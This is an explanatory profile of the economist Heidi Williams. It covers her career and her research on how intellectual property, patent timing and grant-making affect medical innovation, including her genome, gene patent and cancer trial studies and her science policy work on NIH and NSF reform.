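# Heidi Williams: Economist of Innovation and Science Policy

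## Who is Heidi Williams, and how did her academic career unfold?

Heidi Williams is an American economist who studies why some technologies get developed and others do not. Most of her evidence comes from medicine. On her website, she describes her subject as how policy changes affect innovation, productivity and economic growth. She is the Orvil E. Dryfoos Professor in Economics and Public Affairs at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where she was also an undergraduate. She edits the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* and works on contract as an adviser to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the agency that estimates what congressional bills would cost. She also has posts at two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Institute for Progress (IFP). In 2015 she won a MacArthur Fellowship, often called the "genius grant".

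### The ideas behind her field

The economics of innovation is the study of what leads people and firms to develop new technologies, and with what effects. It starts from the fact that a firm that spends ten years on a discovery cannot easily stop its rivals from using it. A competitive market may therefore reward such work too little and produce too little of it. Governments respond in part with intellectual property, which is legal control over the use of an invention or information, through patents, contracts or other means. This control lets the inventor keep a larger share of the invention's value to society.

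It can also hinder later research. Many products build on somebody else's earlier discovery, which economists call follow-on innovation. The owner of the first discovery and the firm that wants to build on it can in principle agree on a licence that avoids any loss, but bargaining takes time and money, talks break down, and some useful research never happens. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the paper that came out of her doctoral research, Williams (2010) pointed out that economists had a well-developed theory of this second effect but very little evidence about it.

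Controlled experiments with patent policy would be impractical, so Williams looks for "natural" ones, Christopher Snyder, a Dartmouth economist who teaches her work, explained in Dartmouth's *Heidi Williams ’03 Named MacArthur ‘Genius’*. A natural experiment is an event or rule that treats similar cases differently for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which lets a researcher measure its effect. Suppose two equally promising drugs get different lengths of patent protection because of an accident of timing. If firms later do more research on one than on the other, the protection is a good candidate for the cause. But if lawyers had fought harder for the more promising drug, the comparison would mostly reflect the drugs' difference in promise, and much of the work in such a study goes into ruling that out. Finding data is also difficult. "The hardest part is trying to find matches between data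 and methodology," Williams told the student newspaper in *Heidi Williams ’03 awarded MacArthur grant*.

Williams spends more of her time on metascience now than she did a decade ago. Metascience is the study of how science is organised and funded, with the aim of improving it. *The Metascience 101 Podcast Series*, the IFP's introduction to the subject, uses the phrase "science of science".

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) comes up at nearly every stage of Williams's career. It is a private non-profit network of research economists based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of its affiliates hold university jobs elsewhere. The NBER runs their conferences, administers many of their grants, and circulates their working papers for comment before journals review them.

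### From codes to economics

Williams came to economics late, through cryptography. As a high-school student in North Dakota, she entered science fairs with new ways to crack German ciphers from the Second World War, and her father drove her two hours to get the books she needed, according to Smialek's Bloomberg profile, *MIT's Williams Decodes Economics of Gene Sequencing*. She also won an undergraduate writing contest sponsored by the journal *Cryptologia*, whose editor learned only afterwards that she was still in high school. When he heard that she was going to Dartmouth, he emailed a friend there, the mathematician Dorothy Wallace, and told her to grab Williams the minute she arrived. Williams came to Wallace's office in her first week.

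Wallace became her undergraduate adviser. Through an internship in Dartmouth's Women in Science Project, Williams co-wrote a chapter for a calculus textbook, and Wallace was still using a version of it in 2015. Her senior thesis dealt with elliptic curves and cryptology. Points on an elliptic curve can be "added" by a geometric rule that is easy to apply but very hard to reverse, which makes the curves useful for encryption. Wallace recalled that Williams proved a theorem in the thesis, but that a graduate student at another institution had already proved and published it.

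She received her degree in mathematics in 2003, having won a Truman Scholarship, a Rhodes Scholarship, and a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation. *Glamour* magazine had also named her to its list of top college women for 2002. Wallace, who was sorry to lose a mathematician, said the Truman led her to economics. The scholarship is for students who plan to enter public service, and Wallace told Dartmouth that it required a year of socially valuable work and that Williams "got bit by the socially valuable service bug."

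A teacher told that story with a laugh twelve years later, but the other recollections fit it reasonably well. Williams has said that the economics department "adopted" her late in her senior year. One of its professors, Douglas Staiger, supervised her in an independent study that year, although she had no previous experience in the department. They met weekly to discuss economics, and Staiger remembered how quickly she could take in deep and complex ideas. The Dartmouth also dates her interest in medical technologies to her time at the college. In 2015 she explained that interest using the example of heart attacks, which patients survive far more often than they did in the 1970s, largely because medical technology has improved. She wanted to know "whether we're getting the right technologies, the most socially valuable ones".

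She went to Pembroke College, Oxford, on the Rhodes Scholarship, and in 2004 completed a master's degree in development economics, the economics of poorer countries. She then worked at the NBER before starting a doctorate. Snyder got to know her in the years after Dartmouth, when she was a research assistant to Michael Kremer, a Harvard economist who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on global poverty. The research assistantship and the NBER job were probably the same position.

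Working for Kremer suited Williams's interests. In 1998 he had written about patent buyouts, in which a government pays an inventor for a patent and then lets everyone use the invention for free. A buyout is meant to reward the inventor without hindering follow-on work. In 2010 Williams and Kremer wrote a survey of other ways to reward innovation, and in her genome paper that year she gave a buyout as one example of what might have been done differently. She and Kremer were still collaborating in 2015, when they were working with Snyder on a paper about vaccines.

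### Harvard, and the year after

Williams received her PhD in economics from Harvard in 2010. In the acknowledgements to her genome paper, she thanks David Cutler, Lawrence Katz and Amy Finkelstein as her "PhD advisers". Her own list is a better authority than RePEc Genealogy, a user-edited online record of economists' advisers, which names only Cutler and Katz. It may omit Finkelstein because she was a professor at MIT, not Harvard.

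Finkelstein, who studies health insurance and health care delivery, later became Williams's colleague at MIT, her co-author, and her fellow director of an NBER research program.

The record is least clear for the months between Williams's doctorate and her first professorship. In the summer of 2010 she presented the genome paper at an NBER workshop on ageing, still listed under Harvard. She became an NBER faculty research fellow that year and started at MIT in 2011. AcademicJobs' *Heidi Williams*, a secondary profile, also lists her as a Visiting Fellow in Aging Research at the NBER, but gives no dates. That fellowship fits most naturally between Harvard and MIT. The genome paper's funding also supports that timing, since the paper acknowledges a grant to the NBER from the National Institute on Aging, the federal agency for research on old age. This evidence is not conclusive, because the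 institute also funds graduate students, and she might have held the fellowship before she finished her degree.

### MIT, Stanford and Dartmouth

Williams joined the MIT economics department as an assistant professor in 2011. By 2015 she held the Class of 1957 Career Development chair, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *About Heidi's Work*. The National Science Foundation gave her $430,000 through its CAREER program, which supports junior faculty who are strong in both research and teaching. In 2015 she won both a Sloan Research Fellowship and the MacArthur. Staiger and another Dartmouth economist, Jonathan Skinner, both remarked at the time that she was younger than the usual MacArthur winner.

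She had tenure by the 2018–19 academic year, when she was one of five tenured women in MIT's economics faculty of 41. The department promoted her to full professor that year, and she held that rank when she left for Stanford in July 2019. *Department of Economics*, the department's annual report to MIT's president, records her colleagues' "great disappointment" that she had accepted Stanford's offer. A paragraph earlier, the same report lists her as a departing associate professor, and that lower rank appears in some accounts of her career. The likeliest explanation is that MIT had approved the promotion, but she had spent most of her last year there in the old rank.

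Williams was a visiting faculty member at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) in 2013 and 2018. From 2019 she was Stanford's Charles R. Schwab Professor of Economics, with a senior fellowship at SIEPR and a courtesy appointment in the law school that suited her extensive work on patents. She joined the IFP as its director of science policy in 2022, while at Stanford.

She moved to Dartmouth in 2023, twenty years after graduating from it. The following year, the college's trustees gave endowed posts to 14 professors, including Williams, who received the Dryfoos chair. The economics department announced her appointment on 21 November in *Heidi Williams Named to Endowed Professorship* (2024). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Heidi Williams* also lists a visiting position at Harvard Business School, in the unit that studies entrepreneurship.

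### At the NBER

Williams has belonged to the NBER since 2010, first as a faculty research fellow and now as a research associate. She has also helped run two parts of it. She now holds only one of those jobs, although several online biographies still list both.

Williams no longer codirects the NBER's Health Care program, which she and Finkelstein took over from Jonathan Gruber of MIT, who had run it since 2009. The NBER's undated *Amy Finkelstein and Heidi Williams Named Codirectors of Health Care Program* refers to Williams as a Stanford professor and to another of Finkelstein's directorships as having ended in 2020, so the handover came in 2020 or soon after. In 2023 the NBER merged the program with one on health economics. One program had covered smoking and other personal behaviour and the other hospitals and insurance, but by then many of the 241 researchers involved worked on both.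 Christopher Carpenter of Vanderbilt University and Finkelstein became directors of the combined program, according to the NBER's *Health Care and Health Economics Programs Merge*. Williams remains a member.

She continues to direct the Innovation Policy working group with Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern University economist who studies how scientific progress contributes to growth. They succeeded Scott Stern of MIT. Stern had founded the group with Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner more than two decades earlier, according to the NBER's *Benjamin Jones, Heidi Williams to Lead Innovation Policy Working Group*. Jones and Williams organised the group's two-day summer meeting in July 2026.

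The two of them are also the contacts for the teaching at the group's Innovation Research Boot Camp, a week of lectures for about 25 doctoral students and recent PhDs. The camp exists because economics departments rarely teach innovation as a course of its own, even though it bears on growth, inequality, trade and public finance, as the NBER explains in its call for applications. A student who wants to work on innovation may therefore never meet the basic ideas in one place. The NBER scheduled the fifth camp for July 2026, with money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Williams was due to share a session with Jeff Kling of the CBO and chair a closing panel on careers. Two of the three people the organisers hoped to have on that panel worked for Coefficient Giving and the third for the IFP, which suggests that the organisers wanted students to consider careers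 outside universities.

### The journal and the honours

Williams was a co-editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019 and 2020, and succeeded Enrico Moretti as lead editor in January 2021. Kling is one of her two co-editors. The journal belongs to the American Economic Association, the main professional body for economists in the United States. Unlike most academic journals, it publishes essays for economists outside the author's speciality, and students and officials also read it.

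Her six years as lead editor are nearly over. In August 2026 the association asked its members to suggest a successor who would start in January 2027 (Rousseau, 2026, *Journal of Economic Perspectives Editor Search*).

Most of her later honours came while she was at Stanford. The Econometric Society, an international society for mathematical and statistical economists, elected her a fellow in 2020. In 2021 she shared the ASHEcon Medal, which the American Society of Health Economists gives every two years to researchers aged 40 or under. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her in 2023 as one of 269 new members across all fields (SIEPR, *Heidi Williams elected to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences*, 2023).

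### Williams as a mentor

Several people who have worked with Williams talk about her mentoring before her research. While at MIT, she regularly hired Dartmouth students and recent graduates as research assistants at the NBER, and Snyder often sent her his best. One of them, Mahnum Shahzad, a 2015 Dartmouth graduate in economics and mathematics, called her "the definition of a great mentor" and "kind of a legend" in the economics department. Shahzad said professors there could not get through an advanced theory class without mentioning her work. Erzo Luttmer, another Dartmouth economist, called her "genuinely nice".

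All of this praise comes from Dartmouth people in 2015, who were unlikely to criticize a former student to the college news office in the week she won a MacArthur. Her awards for undergraduate teaching, graduate teaching and advising doctoral students are better evidence, as is the regret the MIT department expressed at her leaving in an annual report that is otherwise mostly lists. It is harder to establish how many doctoral students she has supervised and where they went, because her RePEc Genealogy entry, which readers can add to, lists no students.

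One of the grants under her name at the NBER is for doctoral students who study how to identify and develop mathematical talent in young people.

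## Which studies made her name, and what did they find?

Williams's best-known study is still her 2013 genome paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*. To measure how intellectual property affects follow-on innovation, she needed many similar discoveries, some controlled by a firm and some free to everyone, and the race to sequence the human genome had produced thousands of them.

### The human genome

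A gene is a stretch of DNA, and sequencing it means working out the order of its chemical letters. Scientists can then look for variants that cause disease, and laboratories can offer tests for them. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the whole genome in three years. The public project then moved its deadline to 2003 and promised a rough draft sooner. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped sequencing at that point, but the public project continued until April 2003, by which time it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

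Public laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera let anyone view its data if they agreed not to pass it on or use it commercially. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for fuller access, and any firm that wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Celera imposed these terms by contract. It also applied for gene patents, but most of the applications failed. Its restrictions on a gene ended once the public project sequenced that gene. Customers knew this would happen by 2003 but paid anyway because, in Venter's words, they "didn't want to wait for it."

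Williams identified 1,682 genes that Celera held in this way, about 6 percent of all human genes. For each gene, she counted the papers linking it to a disease or other trait, recorded whether scientists had established such a link, and checked whether any laboratory offered a test by 2009.

Her simplest comparison is between Celera's genes and the 2,851 others first sequenced in 2001. Over the next eight years, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered tests for 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the rest. But Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with. Some public laboratories had targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, and scientists had written less about Celera's genes before 2001. When Williams adjusted for those earlier papers, the gap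 in publications shrank from 0.88 per gene to 0.33.

She then followed the same genes over time, since a gene's medical promise does not change on the day a contract lapses. The number of papers on a Celera gene jumped in the first year after the gene became public and stayed at the higher level. If researchers had been holding back finished work until the restrictions ended, the number would have spiked and then fallen, which she did not find.

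Her cleanest test leaves out the genes that Celera never held. The public project sequenced 1,047 of Celera's genes in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the earlier literature on a gene did not predict in which year it would be sequenced. As far as she could tell, the two groups differed only in that Celera controlled the second for an extra year. New papers soon appeared at similar rates for both groups, but through 2009 scientists had still linked fewer of the 2003 genes to any trait. That gap is statistically significant in only four of the years, and in two of those only by a loose standard.

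Williams summed up the loss as 20 to 30 percent of later research and product development, but her estimates vary more widely. With her fullest set of controls, the loss is about 12 percent for papers and 22 percent for diagnostic tests. When she followed the same genes over time, she found a loss of 45 percent for papers. She also calculated that there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests without Celera's restrictions. Those totals come from the simple comparison, which does not adjust for the genes' earlier promise. Her adjusted estimates, applied to the same 1,682 genes, imply closer to 550 papers and 24 tests.

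Williams had no direct record of the licence negotiations, but she offered some likely reasons why firms didn't just buy licences. A firm with an idea for a test had to describe it to Celera, which made gene-based products itself and could copy the idea. Celera also could not easily tell how much the firm would have to spend on development, so it might ask for too much. Academics did not need a licence, but some were nervous about the terms. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

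The study does not settle whether the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers credited the company with speeding up the public project, and getting the genome earlier may have been worth more than the research Celera's contracts discouraged. Some of that research may also have moved to other genes, in which case the total loss was smaller than the loss on Celera's genes.

### Gene patents

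Celera's control did not depend on patents, but many readers took the Celera result as evidence against gene patents. Williams and Bhaven Sampat, an economist who studies patents and medical research, studied gene patents directly in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019). They matched the gene sequences named in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment.

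They first found that patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before anyone patented them. Firms had picked the genes that scientists were going to study anyway, so a naive comparison of patented and unpatented genes would hide harm from patents. The bias runs the other way for Celera's genes, where a naive comparison would exaggerate the harm from the company's contracts.

One of their designs deals with this by comparing genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. Someone had thought each of these genes worth an application, so the two groups should be more alike than patented genes and all other genes. But the patent office may have approved the better applications. Their other design therefore uses differences among patent examiners, some of whom approve far more applications than others. If the office assigns examiners without regard to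 a gene's promise, the assignment is a natural experiment, and researchers can compare what happened to genes whose applications went to lenient and strict examiners. With both designs, they found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on follow-on innovation.

A plausible explanation for the different results is that the two protections worked differently, though neither study tests it. A patent applicant has to publish the invention, so a scientist can read a patented sequence without signing anything. Celera required researchers to accept its terms before seeing any of its data, which could have deterred researchers before they knew whether they had an idea worth licensing. The patent result is also an average, so a particular patent holder could still have blocked a particular test.

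### Cancer drugs and the patent clock

After studying research that builds on a discovery, Williams looked at research that never starts, working with Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Benjamin Roin, a patent scholar at MIT. Their 2015 paper, *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, began with a puzzle about lung cancer drugs. Regulators had approved eight new ones in the previous five years, all for patients with the most advanced form of the disease, but had never approved a drug to prevent it. One of the eight, Avastin, extended life from 10.3 months to 12.3.

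Prevention may be scientifically harder, but Williams and her coauthors suspected that the patent system also contributed. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies file when they discover a compound because a rival might otherwise file first. They cannot sell the drug until they have shown that it works. In cancer, that usually means showing that patients live longer, which takes more time when patients would live longer anyway.

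Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 illustrate the difference. The trial in patients whose cancer had spread took 3 years, while the one in patients with early, localized cancer took 18. If each had tested a new drug whose maker filed for a 20-year patent on the trial's first day, the late-stage drug would have had 17 years of protected sales and the early-stage drug 2. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 gives some companies back part of the time they spend on trials, but it adds no more than five years, so the early-stage drug would still have had at most 7. A company paid for the actual 3-year trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year one.

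Society also prefers a drug that arrives sooner, so it is not enough to show that long trials put firms off. The authors' model compares how fast a delay erodes the firm's reward with how fast it erodes the drug's value to everybody. Let *t* be the years from filing to sale, and let *δ* be the weight on each year relative to the year before, which falls below 1 because money now is worth more than money later and because a better drug may come along. If firms are as patient as society, the share of the drug's useful life that falls under patent, in present value, is

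1 − δ^(20 − t)

With *δ* at 0.95, the maker of the late-stage drug has patent protection for 58 percent of the drug's useful life, and the maker of the early-stage drug has it for about 10 percent. If the patent ran for a fixed number of years from the first sale, *t* would drop out of the formula and both makers would get the same share. If firms are more impatient than society, the bias is worse, and they would favour short projects even under a perfect patent system.

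To test the idea, Williams and her coauthors linked cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Combinations with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials. Patients whose cancer had spread were eligible for nearly 12,000 trials, and patients with localized cancer for about 6,000. Fewer than 500 trials were for prevention.

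Early cancers might get fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific openings, and blood cancers help test this explanation. For leukaemias and lymphomas, regulators accept blood counts and similar measures, called surrogate endpoints, as evidence that a drug works, so a trial need not wait for patients to die. Unlike in other cancers, blood cancer patients with better survival prospects do not get fewer trials. Blood cancers could still differ from other cancers in some way that makes research easier. If so, the deadliest blood cancers should attract more trials than other equally deadly cancers, even though a surrogate endpoint saves little time there. They do not, which makes the comparison a good deal more convincing.

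The authors also compared publicly and privately funded trials. A 10-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and roughly 13 percent fewer private ones. Public bodies funded essentially all of the 120 or so trials that ran longer than 20 years and had a known sponsor. The exceptions were six Bristol-Myers Squibb trials whose recorded lengths of more than 60 years look like typing errors. The registry gives no sponsor for about half of all trials, so this evidence is less complete than the evidence on blood cancers. But it fits the history of the six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent cancer, each of which relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

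The figure people quote from the paper is 890,000 years of life lost among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003. Williams and her coauthors calculated it by estimating how much survival in other cancers would have improved since 1973 if it had followed the same path as survival in blood cancers. The average shortfall was 13 percentage points of five-year survival, or about one year of life per patient. Valued at $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion for that single group of patients, but the margin of error runs from $7 billion to $172 billion. They call the estimate "rough at best". It also covers the total loss from long trials, including delays that would discourage even a perfectly patient government, so it overstates the loss caused by patents and corporate impatience.

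They proposed three remedies:

- **Surrogate endpoints.** Regulators could accept more of them, and governments could pay to find and validate them. Much of the progress against heart disease came from drugs that companies tested on blood pressure and cholesterol, measures that a long federal study in Framingham, Massachusetts, had tied to heart disease. A bad surrogate is dangerous, however. Levels of the protein PSA rise with prostate cancer, but a drug that lowers PSA may not help anyone live longer.
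- **A later clock.** Protection could start when a drug reaches the market. The simplest way is for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, to bar generic copies for a fixed period after approval, as it already does for 12 years with some biologic drugs.
- **Subsidies.** Public money could go to trials for prevention and early-stage disease.

Starting the patent clock later helps only to the extent that patents are the problem, and the study could not separate the effect of patents from that of firms' impatience. Surrogate endpoints and research subsidies help in either case.

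Maya Durvasula has since joined the team. Its latest paper, *Missing Markets for Innovation* (2025), is about new uses for existing drugs and is listed as an NBER working paper on RePEc's *Heidi L. Williams*. The cancer paper had already mentioned one example, tamoxifen, a breast cancer treatment that was approved for prevention in 1998 based on a publicly funded trial.

### Newborns and patients who move

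Williams's other well-known early work is about what medical care achieves. As a doctoral student, she worked with Douglas Almond, Joseph Doyle and Amanda Kowalski on babies who weighed close to 1,500 grams at birth, the threshold below which doctors classify a newborn as having "very low birth weight". A baby of 1,490 grams is hardly different from one of 1,510, but the lighter baby gets extra treatment because of the label. *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (Almond, Doyle and colleagues, 2010) uses this difference in treatment to measure how much the extra care helps.

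Using records of US births from 1983 to 2002, Almond and colleagues found that babies just under the line were about one percentage point less likely to die in their first year than those just over it, even though smaller babies normally face a higher risk of death. Their hospital care cost about $4,000 more, on top of an average of $40,000. Almond and colleagues estimated that saving a life cost about $550,000 in 2006 dollars.

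Hospitals often round birth weights, so the records contain an unusually large number of babies at exactly 1,500 grams. If the hospitals that round are worse, or treat sicker babies, these births will raise the death rate on the heavier side of the line and make the extra care look more effective than it is. In *Saving Babies?* (2011), Alan Barreca and three co-authors showed that the results of Almond and colleagues changed a lot when they left out births right around the threshold. The original team replied in the same journal that year, conceding that the estimated benefit falls without those babies. But they said that it remains large, and that it hardly changes in lower-quality hospitals, where the benefit was concentrated. The basic finding probably holds, but the $550,000 figure deserves less confidence than it did in 2010.

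With Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Gentzkow, Williams studied why older Americans on Medicare, the federal insurance program, use much more care in some regions than in others. The cause could be differences among patients or among doctors and hospitals, and people who move can help separate the two. Suppose a patient leaves a region where the average person uses $8,000 of care a year for one where the average is $12,000. The place explains the gap if the patient's own use rises by the full $4,000, and differences among patients explain it if that use does not change. *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (2016) attributes 40 to 50 percent of the variation to patients and the rest to places. "We find it is about 50/50," Williams told MIT's news office, as quoted in *Medical Spending Variation* (2016) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

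In the working-paper version of *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, the three economists traced much of the patients' share to differences in health, and found no sign that it came from habits patients had formed in the region they left. So a policy that made doctors in expensive regions behave like doctors in cheap ones would close only about half the gap, and some of the savings may come from cutting care that helps patients. The three economists later used people who move to study how places affect death rates and, with Dean Li, to study risky use of prescription opioids.

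### The MacArthur Fellowship and the Supreme Court

The MacArthur Foundation, which usually awards fewer than 25 fellowships a year, announced Williams's on 29 September 2015. It paid $625,000 over five years, which she could spend as she liked. "I was completely speechless," she said in MIT News' *Heidi Williams wins MacArthur “genius grant”* (2015). The unrestricted money suited the way she worked, since the genome and cancer papers had each required her to build a new dataset. She told MIT News that her advisers and colleagues had encouraged her to take the time to do so.

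The MacArthur Foundation cited those datasets among its reasons, along with her inventive ways of establishing cause and her grasp of regulatory law, biology and medical research. It described the genome, gene patent and cancer studies, and noted that the genome finding appeared in arguments submitted to the US Supreme Court in a 2013 case on gene patents.

That case was *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics*. Myriad held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which certain mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In June 2013 the Court ruled unanimously that isolating a natural stretch of DNA does not make it patentable.

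In the January 2013 version of the genome paper, Williams wrote that she knew of no direct evidence on how gene patents had affected later products. She and Sampat provided some in a 2015 working paper, two years after the ruling, and it did not support the claim that gene patents had held back research. Having this evidence earlier might not have changed the outcome, because the Court's decision depended on whether isolated DNA is a product of nature, not on incentives.

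## Why did she move into science policy, and what has she done there?

In June 2022 the Institute for Progress (IFP) hired Williams as its director of science policy, and she kept her chair at Stanford. Her job was to turn academic findings into recommendations officials could use and to deal directly with Congress and the federal science agencies, according to the IFP's *Heidi Williams Joins IFP as Director of Science Policy* (2022).

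The IFP was then about a year old. Besides metascience, it works on skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. Its staff write reports, brief congressional offices and advise agencies. Foundations such as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Open Philanthropy fund this work, and the IFP takes no money from companies or foreign governments (Institute for Progress' *Team*).

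### Her reasons

Williams has said more about why the work matters than about why she took the job. In the first episode of the Institute for Progress' *Metascience 101*, she argued that research is worth far more to society than to whoever pays for it, so the country should spend "a lot more" on it. Patents alone can't raise spending enough, because many of the basic discoveries universities make can't be patented. That research depends on grants, mostly from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields.

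She also thinks the agencies could get more out of the money they already have. A biomedical scientist may wait 18 months for an NIH grant, and then has to fit a student's five-year PhD around a grant of a different length. At many medical schools, researchers must raise nearly all of their own salaries. Scientists have given her the impression that they often work on what they promised a funder instead of their best ideas. She said much of the remedy is "bread-and-butter process improvements".

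A finding by Kyle Myers of Harvard Business School changed Williams's thinking. He found that it costs the NIH a great deal to draw established scientists into a new subject. Williams concluded that an agency worried about a neglected disease should offer fellowships to students and postdocs who haven't yet chosen a speciality. Myers measured the cost of moving senior people, so the idea that fellowships would be cheaper is Williams's own reasonable inference.

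Her model for how evidence can change policy comes from development economics, the subject of her master's degree. Many people once assumed that the poor would waste cash. Economists ran randomised trials comparing cash with food and other aid, and the results made cash transfers respectable. Williams called this "an example that I find very inspiring" and wanted science funders to try the same thing.

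### Putting grant-making on trial

In November 2022 Williams launched the Science for Progress Initiative with Paul Niehaus, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, who had worked on those cash trials. The initiative is based at the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre at MIT that promotes randomised trials. Amy Finkelstein, Williams's former adviser, founded J-PAL's North American branch and is the named investigator on a $750,000 grant to the initiative from the Sloan Foundation (2023). Open Philanthropy recommended another $649,176 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab* (2022).

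Funders were already trying new methods, but seldom in a way that let anyone learn from them. One popular idea was the "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer champion a proposal the others would reject. When J-PAL announced the initiative, Williams said that doctors learn whether a medicine works by comparing patients in a randomised trial, and she wanted funders to have something similar. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) supports her caution, concluding that golden tickets do worse than funding the runners-up.

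J-PAL's *Learn more about the Science for Progress Initiative* raises the question of whether peer review leads to more valuable science than leaving the choice to individual program managers. A funder could test this by randomly splitting its eligible proposals into two groups with equal budgets. Outside scientists would pick the winners in one group and program managers in the other. Because the split is random, both groups should contain about the same share of good ideas, and any lasting difference between the funded projects would come from how the funder chose them. The funder would have to decide in advance what counts as success, and the people judging the results shouldn't know which method had picked each project.

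Breakthroughs are rare, so a trial needs many grants to detect a difference in how often they occur. Suppose 10 percent of the grants chosen by peer review lead to a major paper, against 12 percent of those chosen by managers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the funder would need about 3,800 grants in each group. Counting all papers would take fewer grants but reveal less about breakthroughs. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2024), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, made the same point about trials of grant lotteries, warning that these trials can be less practical and more expensive than they first appear.

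The initiative offered researchers up to $500,000 for a full trial, $75,000 for a pilot and $10,000 to develop a proposal. It aimed to decide on applications within two weeks, according to J-PAL's *Science for Progress Initiative (SfPI) Rolling Request for Proposals (RFP)*. That target held Williams's own program to the speed she wanted from the government.

J-PAL does not appear to have published results from any trial the initiative funded. At the launch, it described two related projects. Williams, Niehaus and several colleagues planned a large survey of how American biomedical laboratories are managed. A separate Harvard Business School team that included Myers was developing management training for laboratories and planned to test it in a randomised trial with money from an alumni donor.

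### What she wanted the NIH and NSF to change

Williams made most of her public case in 2023. In May she introduced *Building a Better NIH*, eight short papers by different scholars that the IFP produced with Brookings and two other groups. She wrote in Brookings' *Building a better NIH* that the agency spends about $47 billion a year, so spending it even slightly better could do a great deal of good. The average age of its lead researchers had risen from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008, and they reported spending 44 percent of their time on grant paperwork. Some of the rise in age probably reflects longer scientific training, which the NIH only partly controls.

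Several of the papers dealt with risk. Pierre Azoulay of MIT found that scientists who took more risks, by any of four measures, do worse when they apply to renew the NIH's standard grant. Paula Stephan and Chiara Franzoni offered one reason reviewers may undervalue bold proposals. A project with a 5 percent chance of a result worth 100 has a higher expected value than one with a 90 percent chance of a result worth 3. But the NIH's scoring mixes up how much a result would matter with how likely it is, so a reviewer may count a low probability twice. They proposed testing a form on which reviewers assess the two separately. Myers wanted the NIH to make experiments on its own methods an explicit goal.

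Williams disclosed that she was a part-time, unpaid NIH employee under a program that lends academics to federal agencies. The position gave her some inside knowledge of the agency she wanted to reform, but also a tie to it that readers needed to know about.

In August she turned to delays, in a *Washington Post* op-ed that the IFP republished as *Funding Delays Are Slowing Scientific Progress* (2023). A scientist applying to the NIH could wait up to 20 months for money, by which time the opportunity might have passed. She blamed Congress more than the agencies and asked for three changes:

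- Congress should let the NIH make some awards without outside peer review. The NSF already could, and its staff made some awards within a month. Fast Grants, a private program set up during the pandemic, decided within two weeks.
- Congress should let the NSF reject weak proposals quickly. It had to review every application in full, while the NIH could drop some before its reviewers discussed them. Williams's own first NIH application went that way.
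- Both agencies should give a larger share of their money to individual scientists and less to specific projects, so that researchers could change course when a better idea came along.

The examples show that agencies can move faster, but not how much science improves when they do or how many good proposals they would miss by deciding quickly.

The best evidence for the third change is a 2011 study by Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. They compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH project grants. The Howard Hughes group opened up more new lines of research and published more high-impact papers. But the institute selects scientists for exceptional promise, and matching them on past achievements may not remove that advantage. Williams had written in May that there was "genuine uncertainty"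 about whether the NIH should fund people or projects. That is compatible with the op-ed if the new awards are pilots, as she suggested near the end of it, but recommending a "larger share" of the budget goes further than the evidence supports. Caleb Watney, the IFP's co-founder, has also pointed out that funding people can favour those already well known.

In her third piece of 2023, a comment in *Nature*, Williams, Matt Clancy, Dan Correa, Jordan Dworkin, Niehaus and Watney asked why findings like Azoulay's so rarely change anything. The IFP republished it as *To Speed Up Scientific Progress, We Need to Understand Science Policy* (2023). They attributed the problem to academics not knowing which questions officials need answered. For example, a 2007 paper on the rise of team science had more than 3,700 citations, but a funder could not act on it without further work on what it implied for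 grants or careers.

Clancy and colleagues recommended that academics spend time in government, work with think tanks, and give each other more credit for useful research. Their best example was Myers and Lauren Lanahan, who as doctoral students spent six months evaluating a federal program that funds research in small businesses. The evaluation was important to testimony before Congress and led to several academic papers. The case for think tanks is less disinterested, because Clancy and Correa had ties to the groups whose programs the article recommended: the IFP, J-PAL and the Federation of American Scientists. Correa led the Federation, and Open Philanthropy, where Clancy worked, funded both the IFP and the J-PAL initiative.

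### What the agencies did

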